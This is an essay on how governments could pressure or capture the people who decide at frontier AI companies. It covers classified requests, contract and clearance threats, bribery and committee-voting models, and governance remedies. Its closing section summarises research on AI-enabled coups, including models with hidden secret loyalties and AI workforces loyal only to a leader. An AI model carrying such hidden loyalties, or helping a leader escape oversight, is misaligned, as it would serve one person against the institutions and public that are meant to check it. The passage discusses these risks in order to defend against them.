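In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Apple had received such a notice the month before. The notice reportedly demanded access to encrypted material that customers around the world had stored in iCloud. Apple couldn't read material protected by its Advanced Data Protection feature, because only the customers' devices held the keys. Later in February Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain. The Record pointed out that if the notice was the reason, the law prohibited Apple from saying so.

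Apple challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance. The Home Office asked the tribunal not even to list the first hearing publicly. The judges refused, calling this "a truly extraordinary step." In *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), they also rejected the Home Office's request to keep the parties' names and the nature of the case secret.

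Five members of the US Congress had asked the tribunal to let them discuss the reported notice with Apple. The judges replied that they had no power to allow this and that the lawmakers could ask the Home Secretary. Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, wrote that she had not known about the issue until the press reported it.

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that Britain had replaced the notice with one covering only British users. The tribunal then dismissed Apple's case because circumstances had changed, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*. IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order* reports that Apple filed a new complaint in July 2026. The government still wouldn't confirm that any notice existed. Britain's Information Commissioner had upheld its refusal to answer a freedom-of-information request about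 the first notice.

On November 19, 2026, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal publicly confirmed that the Home Secretary had given Apple a notice. But it held part of the hearing without Apple or the campaign groups that had brought a related case, while a lawyer assisting the tribunal argued on their behalf (Investigatory Powers Tribunal, 2026). It also issued a closed judgment alongside the public one.

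Martin (2026) reports in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that the tribunal found confirming the notice would tell adversaries nothing they couldn't already find elsewhere. This is good evidence that a government can exaggerate the harm of admitting a demand exists. But the judges relied partly on press leaks and on public remarks by President Trump and other American politicians, so they might have ruled differently on a notice that hadn't leaked. They haven't decided whether Apple's notice is lawful, and won't hear that question until the first half of 2027.

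The British government responded that decisions about public safety belong with elected governments and independent judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies." That is a reasonable objection to letting Apple's directors decide British policy. But it was hard for voters to hold ministers responsible for a notice that ministers had refused to acknowledge for almost two years.

### A classified request, step by step

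Suppose the Monday letter is classified, and so is its existence. An agency wants a copy of the company's best model without safeguards, for use in a secret program. The letter is only a request, so the company can lawfully decline.

The company is invented. Its chief executive and security officer have security clearances, but its general counsel doesn't. The chief executive isn't on the board. Two of the seven directors are cleared, and the board has formally excluded the other five. A trust can replace most of the directors, and one of its five trustees is cleared.

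| Who | May they learn of the request? | With whom may they discuss it? | Can they vote on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Yes | Cleared people who need to know | No, but he may be able to answer for the company |
| Security officer | Yes | Cleared people who need to know | No |
| Two cleared directors | Only if they need to know | Cleared people who need to know | Not as a board, because four directors make a quorum |
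| Five excluded directors | No | Nobody | Only on general rules that don't reveal the request |
| General counsel | No | Nobody | No |
| One cleared trustee | Only if she needs to know, which is hard to show | Cleared people who need to know | No, but she can vote to replace directors |
| Four other trustees | No | Nobody | No, but they can vote to replace directors without knowing why |

On Monday the chief executive and the security officer read the letter in a secure room. He wants to agree to the request and she doesn't. She can't ask the general counsel whether the chief executive has the authority to agree, at least not in terms that would reveal the request.

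On Tuesday the chief executive tells the two cleared directors about the demand, though he could have decided they didn't need to know. Both object. They can ask for a full board meeting, but they can't tell the other five directors why, because telling an uncleared colleague could be a crime.

The two directors' best move is to propose a general rule that no model may leave the company without its safeguards unless the board agrees. The other five directors can lawfully vote for this without learning about the request. They will ask why it is urgent, and the two directors can't answer. The chief executive can oppose the rule as bad for business without revealing any secret.

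If the rule fails, the cleared trustee could try to replace some directors. She would first have to learn about the request, then get two more votes from trustees who had to take her word that something was wrong. By Friday the chief executive could have sent the model, and at most three of the 12 directors and trustees would have known about it.

The same secrecy could help a chief executive who wanted to refuse. Officials couldn't easily ask the five excluded directors to replace him over a request those directors weren't allowed to hear about. Even if the board did replace him, his successor might have no clearance and so be unable to read the letter. Part 117 lets a company temporarily exclude a new senior management official while the government considers his clearance, provided a cleared employee can do his classified duties.

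### Remedies and what they cost

The company in the example could clear two more directors and two more trustees, which would give it enough cleared directors for a quorum and enough cleared trustees for a majority. But clearances usually take months and involve intrusive background checks, and foreign citizens generally can't get them. An international trust would also raise a foreign-influence problem, because the government's test in the eCFR's *§ 2004.34 Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)* includes a foreign interest's ability to influence the appointment of even one director.

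Clearing more people also gives the government more say over who takes part. Officials could clear the directors they expected to be helpful and delay clearance for the skeptics. They can later withdraw a clearance, sometimes as a punishment. A former general who already has a clearance is easier to bring in than an AI safety researcher who has never had one, even if the researcher would understand the request better.

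Four cleared directors still couldn't safely hold a secret board meeting, because Delaware directors are entitled to know when their board is meeting. The full board could avoid this problem by setting up a standing committee of its cleared members in advance, with authority to answer classified demands. It could also require the chief executive to show the committee every such demand.

Companies under foreign influence already use directors with security clearances to keep secrets from foreign owners. ISI Defense's *How FOCI Boards Work* explains that when a foreign investor is entitled to a board seat but doesn't control the company, the company needs at least one cleared American as an outside director. Such companies also have a permanent security committee of cleared directors and officers. These arrangements show that a board can run a cleared committee for years, though they weren't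 meant for refusing the US government. However, the uncleared directors can't check what the committee tells them, and officials have fewer people to pressure, as with any small committee.

Outside lawyers with security clearances could help the company contest a demand, and they wouldn't depend on the chief executive for their whole income. But the agency might say they don't need to know about it, and they can't refuse on the company's behalf or tell uncleared directors what they have learned. In the example, the security officer could at least have asked such a lawyer whether the chief executive was exceeding his authority. If the demand is a national security letter, the company can consult a lawyer who has no clearance.

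The simplest remedy is to report that a demand exists without revealing its contents. Developers already do this for national security demands, and the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Letters in Foreign Intelligence Investigations* notes that Congress expressly allowed recipients to disclose the extent of their compliance. But they must report the number of demands in ranges that can start at zero, so readers can't tell whether a company received any. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld the government's refusal to let Twitter publish more precise figures.

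A private report to the board could be more useful. The cleared committee could tell the other directors each quarter whether it had approved an exception to the company's safety rules, without naming the agency or the model. The directors could then ask for clearances or change the committee's members. If the existence of the demand is classified, though, even this report might reveal too much. The company would have to agree on the wording with the government beforehand, and the government might refuse.

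A company could also adopt a rule of declining any voluntary request that the people who must approve it aren't allowed to see. The agency would then have to clear those people or do without the model. The company would probably lose some classified contracts, including ones that nobody on the board would have opposed, and the rule wouldn't work against a binding order.

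## How can a state pressure the people who decide?

If a company declines a government demand, officials may cut it off from federal business, as agencies did to Anthropic in February. They can also pressure the people who make the company's decisions, most of whom have something of their own to lose.

| Means of pressure | Whom it reaches first | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Canceling contracts | The company | Courts, if the government is punishing speech |
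| Withholding licenses | The company | Appeals, though courts rarely review export decisions |
| Investigations | The company and its executives | Courts can narrow requests for documents but seldom stop an investigation |
| Prosecution | Individuals | A judge and jury |
| Revoking clearances | Individuals | Possibly nothing, if the government's view prevails |
| Revoking visas | Foreign employees | Little court review, but it can't touch citizens |
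| Hurting the share price or delaying a listing | Founders, staff and investors | Their willingness to lose money |
| Calling for a leader's removal | The board | Directors can ignore it |

### Contracts, licenses and investigations

In March and April 2025, President Trump issued executive orders against several law firms that had hired or represented people he disliked. CBS News' *DOJ asks appeals court to restore Trump's executive orders targeting law firms* reports that the orders suspended the firms' security clearances, restricted their access to federal buildings and officials, and required government contractors to disclose whether they used the firms. The disclosure requirement meant that a firm could lose clients even if it did no government work itself.

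Trump withdrew his order against the law firm Paul Weiss after it pledged $40 million of free legal work for causes he supported. Nine firms in all made deals, according to CBS News' *Justice Department moves to drop defense of Trump's executive orders*. Four others, Perkins Coie, WilmerHale, Jenner & Block and Susman Godfrey, sued instead, and each won before a different federal judge. Howell (2025) wrote in the first of these rulings, *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*, that no president had ever issued such an order against a law firm.

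The government's appeal was still undecided in late November 2026. The government had moved to drop it in March, then changed its mind a day later without explanation. At the hearing in May, its lawyer said courts can't review a president's decision to revoke a clearance, even if the reason was that someone refused to pay a $1 million bribe, according to Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al* (2026). The judges asked whether they could separate the clearance provisions from the rest of the orders. Morgan (2026), in *Perkins Coie v. DOJ Oral Argument*, took this as a sign that they would strike down everything else, though his organization had supported the firms in court.

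So far, the law firms that sued have done better in court than those that settled probably expected. But a firm deciding in March 2025 couldn't have known that, and its partners could leave for a rival and take their clients with them. A frontier developer's customers can't follow a departing executive so easily, so the developer has more time to fight. It may still have trouble finding lawyers. Masnick (2026), a critic of the settlements, cites reporting that big firms are mostly absent from the lawsuits against the administration's policies.

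Pressure over licenses is harder to fight, because an official can apply it simply by not issuing one. In August 2025, the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales in China in return for export licenses. Neither company had a legal right to the licenses, so suing would probably have meant months without those sales.

An investigation can also hurt a company even if it never reaches a conclusion. Lawyers have to collect documents, executives have to testify, and customers may wait for the outcome. Until recently, a president could remove the heads of some investigating agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, only for reasons like neglect of duty. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ended that protection, as Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits* reports. A president can now fire a commissioner for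 declining to investigate an AI company, even if the commissioner sees no grounds to.

### Joseph Nacchio's prosecution

Joseph Nacchio, the former chief executive of Qwest, claimed that the government punished his company for refusing to help with surveillance. In court papers unsealed in October 2007, he said he met with the National Security Agency on February 27, 2001, more than six months before the September 11 attacks. He said the agency asked Qwest to join a program that the company's top lawyer considered illegal, and that the government withdrew a $200 million contract after Qwest refused, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Pre-9/11 wiretap bid is alleged*.

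Nacchio needed this account for his defense. In December 2005, prosecutors had charged him with 42 counts of insider trading for selling stock in early 2001 while hiding signs that Qwest would miss its revenue targets. He answered that he had expected secret government contracts to bring in enough money to meet them.

The case against Nacchio was substantial. On April 9, 2001, he learned that the revenue Qwest most needed to increase was off by 19 percent. *United States of America v. Joseph P. Nacchio* (McConnell, 2008) recounts that he sold about 1.25 million shares between April 26 and May 15. In September Qwest cut its revenue forecast by $1 billion, and by late that month its stock had lost 60 percent of its January value. A jury convicted him on 19 counts in 2007.

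Some facts favored Nacchio. The jury acquitted him of the charges covering January to March, when the meeting took place. He had announced in October 2000 that he would sell about a million shares a quarter, and his spring sales were only slightly above that. The trial judge kept the classified evidence from the jury, but the appeals judges agreed with that decision. They reasoned that an executive who holds both good and bad secret news must not trade on either, so Nacchio's story couldn't have cleared him even if true.

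They reversed the conviction for a different reason, the exclusion of his expert witness, but the full appeals court reinstated it by five votes to four in February 2009. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that October (JURIST, 2009). Nacchio's final sentence was five years and ten months (Vuong, *Court approves Nacchio's request to drop appeal*).

Nacchio's claim about the lost contract is unresolved. The lead prosecutor called his account "a lie." An unnamed official told the New York Times that Nacchio had misunderstood the agency's proposal, which suggests there was one. emptywheel's *Did Nacchio Lie, or Just Misunderstand?* (2007), a post on a blog sympathetic to parts of his story, quotes both. Government records showed that Qwest was one of more than a dozen suppliers to the group that won a large agency contract in July 2001. This makes a complete blacklisting unlikely, though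 Qwest might have expected a bigger share.

The evidence that prosecutors charged Nacchio because he had refused the agency is weaker still. Nearly five years passed between the meeting and the indictment, and the Securities and Exchange Commission had separately accused Qwest of misreporting about $3 billion of revenue. But officials can easily pressure an executive who has broken the law, because they don't have to invent a charge and he will struggle to prove why they brought it.

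### Clearances and visas

Officials can use a person's security clearance to put pressure on their employer, as well as to shut them out of classified discussions. In April 2025, Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the government's cybersecurity agency who had said the 2020 election was secure. He also suspended the clearances of Krebs's colleagues at SentinelOne, a security company. Krebs resigned a week later and said he would fight the order without involving the company. If officials did this to a developer's security chief, she might leave to protect her colleagues, without the chief executive having to dismiss her.

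Immigration law gives officials similar power over foreign staff. The secretary of state can revoke a visa at any time, and courts can seldom review the decision. In May 2025, after Harvard refused a list of government demands, the Department of Homeland Security withdrew the university's permission to enroll foreign students. A judge blocked this the next day. But that case involved a whole institution, and a developer might find it harder to prove why three of its engineers lost their visas.

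Many of the people who build frontier models are foreign citizens. An American chief executive can't be deported for refusing a demand, but he may give in if he believes his foreign colleagues will be.

### Founders and investors

A chief executive who owns a lot of stock loses money when officials frighten investors. A 10 percent fall in Anthropic's shares from the offering price would cost each founder about $2 billion on paper. The president could perhaps cause a fall of that size with one social media post. Founders can bear such a loss more easily than anyone else, but employees with a mortgage and most of their savings in company stock may be less patient.

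Officials could pressure a company that hasn't listed yet by slowing the Securities and Exchange Commission's review of its prospectus. The law lets a company go ahead after 20 days without approval, but companies nearly always wait for the staff to finish. OpenAI, which reportedly plans to list in 2027, would be exposed to such a delay. There is no public evidence that officials have used this power against an AI developer.

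Paramount's settlement with Trump shows why people suspect this kind of pressure and why it is hard to prove. In July 2025 Paramount, which owns CBS, paid $16 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over a CBS interview with Kamala Harris, although many lawyers thought his case was weak. Paramount was waiting for the Federal Communications Commission to approve its merger with Skydance, in which its controlling stockholder, Shari Redstone, was selling her stake. The commission approved the merger about three weeks later. Paramount said the two matters were unrelated, and Redstone had stayed out of the board's discussions about the settlement, though the other directors knew what she wanted.

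### Calling for a chief executive's removal

On August 7, 2025, Trump wrote that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, was "highly CONFLICTED" and had to resign immediately. A senator had just asked Intel's board about Tan's investments in Chinese companies and about Cadence, a software firm Tan once ran, which had recently pleaded guilty to violating export controls.

Intel's directors supported Tan, who met Trump at the White House four days later. On August 22, Intel announced that the government would take a stake of about 10 percent for $8.9 billion. The money came from grants the government had awarded to Intel but not yet paid. Tan kept his job, and Trump later said that Tan had come in wanting to keep it and ended up giving the country $10 billion.

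Trump's account may be exaggerated. Officials had been considering equity stakes in return for chip grants anyway, and Intel badly needed the cash. The board also had legitimate reasons to ask about Tan's investments. But a public call for Tan's removal gave him a personal reason to reach an agreement quickly, and gave his directors a reason to approve one if they wanted to keep him.

The president's call would probably have been less effective against Mark Zuckerberg, whose voting control protects him from his board. It could be more effective against a hired chief executive whose directors already doubted him, since they could dismiss him for their own reasons and outsiders would not know how much the demand had mattered.

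### When the state changes the company's rules

Officials may not need to threaten the people who decide if they can get a formal role in the company. Intel's agreement gave the government only a limited role. The government received shares but no board seat, and it agreed to vote with the directors on most matters, which if anything made the directors more secure in their positions.

The US Steel agreement went much further. In January 2025, President Biden blocked Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, from buying US Steel. Trump approved the purchase that June after the companies gave the government a "golden share." The share lets the president appoint a director and veto certain decisions, including moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh, sending jobs abroad and closing some plants early. In September, US Steel planned to stop processing steel at a plant in Granite City, Illinois. According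 to the Wall Street Journal, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the chief executive that the government would use its veto, and the company reversed its decision.

A government with a similar share in an AI developer could demand a veto over withdrawing a model from military use or tightening its usage policy. The chief executive could then no longer refuse a government demand by withdrawing the model. Such a share would be more useful to officials than control of the board, because they could use it without persuading any directors.

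The White House accord changes companies' internal arrangements more gently. Trump signed it on September 29, 2026, with Dario Amodei, Sundar Pichai, Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent board committee receives both sets of reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

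This could help directors who would otherwise depend on the chief executive for information. If he quietly let engineers remove a model's safeguards for an agency, the auditor might notice and tell the committee. However, the accord focuses on technical dangers and doesn't obviously cover a contract that allows surveillance. The committee's independence also depends on who elects its members, and at Meta, Zuckerberg elects them.

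The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. But the accord also says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). If Congress did that and let an agency approve the auditors or committee members, officials would gain influence over the people meant to check the company.

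China is an extreme case. Article 7 of its 2017 National Intelligence Law requires every organization and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work and keep it secret. The law allows complaints about officials who exceed their powers, but unlike the US law Yahoo faced in 2007, it has no procedure for challenging a demand in court. Chinese officials and some companies' lawyers point out that Article 7 requires cooperation only "in accordance with law," but a company cannot rely on a court to enforce that limit against the security services.

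The Communist Party also has organizations inside companies. China's Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions they need to operate, and party rules call for one wherever at least three party members work. In state-owned firms, the party committee commonly discusses major decisions before the board does. The committee usually has less formal authority in private firms, and some mainly organize study sessions. The state can also take a small stake in a company. In 2021, a state-backed investor bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and received one of its three board seats.

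A Chinese chief executive can still delay, bargain or comply narrowly, and Chinese companies do resist regulators over money. But no trust or independent committee in China could protect a refusal for long, because the state can pressure every member and the courts won't stop it.

### A negotiator who can't concede

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain from being unable to give way. In his example, if a government's negotiators abroad are free to accept any deal, the other side will press them for more. But if a law limits what they can accept, and the legislature clearly won't meet in time to change it, the other side has to take the offer or leave it.

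Suppose a developer's charter forbids releasing model weights to a government without a vote that takes at least a month to arrange. An official who wants the weights by Friday gains nothing by threatening the chief executive, who can't deliver them that soon. If the official knows this in advance, he may not make the threat.

Italy tried a similar idea in 1991, when it began freezing the assets of kidnapping victims' families so that they couldn't pay ransoms. Kidnappings fell, but they had already dropped far below their 1970s peak, and some families found ways to pay. A developer's rule could fail for the same reason if officials suspected that the chief executive could quietly get around it.

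Nacchio seems to have tried something like this at his 2001 meeting. According to *NSA solicited illegal Qwest mass wiretaps right after Bush inauguration*, a Qwest executive recalled him telling the agency that the company couldn't do what its general counsel had told it not to do, but might take part if there was a legal way. His answer was reasonable, but it wasn't a firm commitment in Schelling's sense, because he told the officials what would change his mind.

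Schelling's argument assumes that officials make threats to get what they ask for, but they may have other reasons. A defense secretary might punish a company to warn its competitors, or simply because he is angry. A company that couldn't comply would then suffer the same penalties as one that could, without the option of ending them by compromising. The state can also try to remove the constraint, for example by pressuring whoever can change the charter or by getting a court order that overrides it.

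The month-long vote would also hold up a lawful safety test, as any veto could.

### Combining bribes and threats

In *Plata o Plomo?* (2006), the economists Ernesto Dal Bó, Pedro Dal Bó and Rafael Di Tella studied what happens when someone can both offer a bribe and threaten punishment. The title is Spanish for "silver or lead," a phrase drug traffickers used to tell officials to accept money or be shot.

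In a simplified version of the model, *c* is the harm to the official from giving in (including a guilty conscience and the risk of being caught), *b* is the bribe, and *p* is the harm he would suffer for refusing. He gives in if *b* + *p* is at least as large as *c*. If *c* is 10 and there is no threat, the bribe must be at least 10. If *p* is 7, a bribe of 3 is enough, and if *p* is 10, he gives in without a bribe.

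Threatening an official takes few resources because the group has to carry out the threat only if the official refuses. The model therefore predicts that corruption will be more common where punishment is easier to inflict. It also predicts that capable people will avoid public office, and that officials with discretion over more resources will face more pressure. The economists use the model to explain why some countries give politicians legal immunity, which makes it harder to threaten them with prosecution.

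The inequality fits a chief executive quite well. If an agency offers him a contract and also mentions an investigation, he may agree because of both, so capture and coercion can occur in the same decision. An auditor who later finds only a small favor might conclude that it was enough to sway him, when most of the pressure came from an unwritten threat.

The model fits less well when the punishment falls on the company. Losing a federal contract hurts a founder with billions of dollars of stock, but a salaried general counsel may care more about her own license to practice law. The model also assumes that carrying out a punishment leaves the punisher worse off. A state may gain overall from punishing one developer if doing so makes the next one easier to pressure.

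A developer can promise to pay an executive's legal bills, and sometimes his fines, but it can't give him immunity from prosecution, which only the state can grant.

The prediction that capable people will stay away probably doesn't apply to founders, who have billions of dollars at stake. It is more worrying for trustees, outside directors and safety officers. Someone who joins a board part-time to prevent a disaster gains very little by staying through a federal investigation, and officials may only need to make the job unpleasant enough that the most independent people turn it down.

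## Which allocation best resists both capture and coercion?

Dividing authority among several people makes a company harder to corrupt or intimidate, but it also makes it more likely that someone will wrongly block a legitimate demand. The best balance seems to be letting the chief executive answer most demands alone, but requiring several people to consent to a few irreversible actions, such as handing over model weights.

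### How many people should have to agree?

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) studies how organizations accept or reject projects when everyone in them sometimes makes mistakes. In its model, a hierarchy accepts a project only if every level approves it, a polyarchy accepts it if any one person does, and a committee accepts it if at least *k* of its *n* members do.

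The same model can describe government demands. Suppose a demand is illegitimate and each person with a say gives in with probability *p*, whether out of greed or fear. (In the earlier bribery model, *p* stood for a punishment.) Someone who decides alone complies with probability *p*. If all *n* people must consent and they decide independently, the company complies with probability *p*ⁿ. When at least *k* of them must consent, the probability is

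P(comply) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) · *p*ʲ · (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, added up from *j* = *k* to *j* = *n*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* people out of *n*.

In the table, each person gives in to an illegitimate demand with probability 0.5 and wrongly blocks a legitimate one with probability 0.1. These numbers and those that follow are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often executives give in.

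| Rule (illustrative numbers) | Complies with an illegitimate demand | Blocks a legitimate demand |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 50% | 10% |
| Any one of three can comply | 87.5% | 0.1% |
| Two of three must consent | 50% | 2.8% |
| All three must consent | 12.5% | 27.1% |

A majority vote does no better than one person against illegitimate demands here, though it blocks fewer legitimate ones. The result changes with *p*, the chance that each person gives in to an illegitimate demand. If *p* is 30 percent, a majority of three gives in 21.6 percent of the time, but if *p* is 70 percent, it gives in 78.4 percent of the time. A majority vote therefore outperforms one person only when its members usually resist. Requiring all three to agree before complying makes giving in to illegitimate demands less likely in either case, but it blocks more than a quarter of legitimate ones.

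Whether to require a third consent depends on how common and how harmful illegitimate demands are. Going from two consents to three reduces compliance with illegitimate demands by 37.5 percentage points and increases wrongful blocking of legitimate ones by 24.3 points. If the two kinds of demand are equally common, requiring the third consent is better as long as the harm from complying with an illegitimate demand is at least 65 percent of the benefit from complying with a legitimate one. If only one demand in ten is illegitimate, the harm has to be about six times the benefit. Sah and Stiglitz prove more generally that an organization facing a worse mix of projects should require more approvals.

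A developer should therefore use different rules for different demands. Requiring three senior people to approve each of the hundreds of requests for user data that OpenAI receives would delay many proper investigations for little benefit. But a company can never get back a copy of its weights, and the harm from handing one over could easily be more than six times the benefit.

Whether the three people vote in turn or all at once also matters. If they consider an illegitimate demand one after another and stop at the first refusal, an average of 1.75 people see it, which saves effort and keeps a secret among fewer people. But Sah and Stiglitz point out that going through the levels in turn causes the longest delays, so a company with a Friday deadline should ask all three at once.

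### What if the same threat reaches everyone?

The 12.5 percent figure is correct only if the three people decide independently. They often won't, because a threat to cut the company off from federal business can frighten everyone who owns its stock.

Suppose that half the time a shared pressure makes all three give in or all three refuse, and half the time they decide separately. The company then complies with an illegitimate demand with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.3125, two and a half times the original 12.5 percent. Requiring seven more people's consent lowers this only to about 25 percent. It also doubles the chance of wrongly blocking a legitimate demand, from about 19 percent to 38 percent, if their judgments about legitimate demands are also shared half the time.

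Picking three people with different weaknesses would be more useful. A founder could lose billions of dollars if the stock falls. A salaried safety officer has less money at stake but may care more about her clearance or her reputation among researchers. A retired judge who owns no stock and wants no further government job would be hard to pressure through either money or career. If officials can get these three to comply with probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, requiring all three to agree lowers the chance of compliance to 8 percent. But if any one of them could comply alone, officials would target the founder.

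The people whose consent the company needs must also be hard to remove. Suppose the chief executive and the head of security must both consent, and each independently gives in half the time. The company then complies 25 percent of the time. But if a chief executive who wants to comply can dismiss a head of security who refuses, and nine times out of ten can find a successor who agrees before the deadline, the probability of compliance rises to 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.475, or 47.5 percent. Without the head of security's veto it would be 50 percent, so the veto does little to prevent compliance, although the chief executive may have to fire someone who can later describe what happened.

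### How to buy a committee for almost nothing

The analysis so far has treated each person's chance of giving in as fixed, but an official can choose whom to pressure and what to offer them. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) finds that a majority committee can be cheaper to corrupt than a single person.

Suppose three directors are voting on whether to hand over a model. If the company complied, each would suffer a harm equivalent to losing 10 units of money. An official offers each director 1 unit for voting yes, plus another 10 if that director's vote decides the outcome.

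If a director's two colleagues vote the same way, her vote can't change the outcome, so she gains 1 by voting yes. If they split, her vote decides. Voting no then leaves her with nothing, while voting yes earns her 11 and does her 10 in harm. Voting yes is better for her in every case, and the same is true for her colleagues. All three therefore vote yes, nobody casts the deciding vote, and the official pays a total of 3. The payment for a yes that doesn't decide the vote could be as small as a penny. Getting a single executive who faced the same harm to comply would cost the official about 10.

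The trick fails if the vote must be unanimous, because every yes is then a deciding vote. The official would have to pay all three directors in full, about 30 in total.

Dal Bó assumes that the directors believe the official will pay and that they can't make binding promises to each other. Under these assumptions, talking to each other doesn't help, because voting yes remains each director's best choice. In practice, officials would rarely make such a precise offer, and a director with a conscience would be reluctant to vote yes. But a cruder approach can work similarly. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, a later paper, cites testimony that the union leader Jimmy Hoffa, who tried to bribe jurors in the 1960s, seemed to be trying to convince each one that he had already bought the others. A juror who thinks the verdict is settled will sell a vote for less. Directors who hear from an official that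 everybody else has agreed should therefore check with each other before voting.

Threats can work like these bribes, though the model covers only payments. An official could let directors know that he will mildly resent any "no" vote and severely punish whoever casts the deciding one. Requiring unanimity helps less against threats than against bribes, because a successful threat takes him almost no money, whether he makes it to one person or to three. But he still needs a threat that works on all three, including the director with the least to lose.

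### Should the votes be secret?

If the official can't see who voted yes, he can base payment only on the result. To be confident of winning a majority vote, he must then offer two directors 10 each, so secrecy raises the price from almost nothing to about 20.

However, secrecy also prevents anyone from holding individual directors responsible. Dal Bó adds a personal penalty for voting yes, such as guilt or losing one's seat. If that penalty is small, say 2, the official can buy an open vote for only 6, and a secret vote is still much better protection. If the penalty is at least twice the harm from the decision itself, the official has to pay as much for an open vote as for a secret one, and open voting also lets outsiders identify and replace the corrupt members.

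If the three directors must agree unanimously to comply and they vote in secret, officials learn from a failed vote that someone refused, but not who. If the vote passes, everyone knows that all three agreed, so none of them can escape responsibility for complying.

A secret ballot gives little protection with only three voters, because officials can guess how each one voted or punish all three. The voters also have to believe that the ballot is secret. *Does Vote Buying Undermine Confidence in Ballot Secrecy?* argues that the offer of a bribe can make people doubt this, and that the doubt can be enough to make them comply. A director who is refusing an intelligence agency has more reason than most voters to have that doubt. The company would also need a sealed record that an independent body could read later, since otherwise a director could block a legitimate safety test for selfish reasons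 and never have to explain why.

A board that prefers majority voting can also let its members switch to unanimity before they vote. In the three-director example, buying the committee costs about 10 if all three must agree to the switch, about 20 if two must agree, and about 30 if any one director can insist on unanimity. Dal Bó warns that this last rule gives every member a veto over everything, which would make most committees useless. A board could avoid that problem by applying the rule only to a short list of government demands.

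### Comparing seven allocations

The table applies this to arrangements that frontier developers use or could adopt. The entries are judgments about how each would handle a demand due by Friday, and a company's charter could change any of them.

| Allocation | Who can comply alone? | Who can replace whom? | Speed | Access to secret demands | Exposure to the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive alone | The chief executive | The board can replace him, unless he controls the votes | Hours | Good | High, because officials need only one person |
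| Founders jointly | A majority of the founders, and often the chief executive | The founders can replace directors; outsiders can't replace the founders | A day | Mixed | Medium; they are rich, but they own the same stock |
| Independent board | A board majority, and often the chief executive | The board can replace him; stockholders can replace the board | Days | Poor without cleared directors | High; directors have other jobs to lose |
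| Trust with appointment power | Not the trust, but often the chief executive | The trust can replace some directors | Weeks or months | Poor | Low this week, higher over a year |
| Nonprofit parent | Not the parent, but often the chief executive | The parent can replace the company's directors | Days, if it is willing | Uneven | Medium; higher if the same people sit on both boards |
| Safety veto | Nobody, if the rule holds | The chief executive can often replace the officer | Hours | Fair | Medium; the officer may have little protection |
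| Joint consent | Nobody | A separate body can remove a holder, for cause | Hours, if prepared | Good only with clearances | Lower; officials must move everyone |

Under the allocations in the first five rows, the chief executive can often comply with the demand before anyone stops him. Only a safety veto or a joint consent requirement changes the outcome by Friday.

When a nonprofit parent and the company have nearly the same board members, the two boards count as one vote in the model, and the probability stays at 0.5. Founders who have worked together for years and own the same stock may also act almost as one vote.

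The power to replace officers can still protect the people who hold vetoes. If only a trust can remove the safety officer, the chief executive can't end her veto by firing her. A trust that protects veto holders well could be more useful than one that tries to supervise the chief executive directly.

### What others have proposed

Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about the most extreme kind of illegitimate demand. They think leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. An executive and a president could each act alone or help each other, so a safeguard against only one of them would leave much of the danger in place.

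One worry is that leaders could build an AI workforce loyal only to themselves, hide secret loyalties inside a model, or keep the most dangerous capabilities for a few people. A loyal AI workforce would also undermine vetoes, because it could replace the engineers who might refuse to strip a model's safeguards. Nobody else would then have to agree or even know, and the probability of complying would rise from *p*ⁿ, when *n* people must agree, back to *p*, when only one must. The systems that control access to the model therefore have to enforce the consent rule, so that nobody can start the work without the required approvals.

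Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers set and enforce rules against misuse, audit models for secret loyalties and share advanced capabilities with several groups. The first two fit well with joint consent, but the third needs care because any group with its own complete copy of a model can comply with a demand alone. With three such groups, the illustrative probability that an agency gets what it wants is 87.5 percent. Giving other groups limited access, so they can inspect a model and use it under the same rules, provides most of the benefit without tripling the number of people officials can ask for the weights.

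*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) is more specific about who should hold authority. It proposes that a named person own every important decision, and that a record show who challenged the decision and whether it could still be stopped. An independent supervisor would work inside each laboratory, with an employee's access and the authority to stop a short list of actions. The chief executive couldn't dismiss the supervisor, whose funding would come from all participating laboratories through a shared fund. A concern would go from a named senior person to the board and then to an outside body, with a time limit for each step. A laboratory would start by publishing a map of who holds each power and who can override it, which it can do without anyone else's agreement.

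The public summary would name the person who approved a decision, including anyone who overrode a warning, but only the supervisor would know who had objected. This matches the recommendation from the bribery model. Anyone who agreed to a bad demand would have to answer for it, and officials would find it harder to identify the person who had refused.

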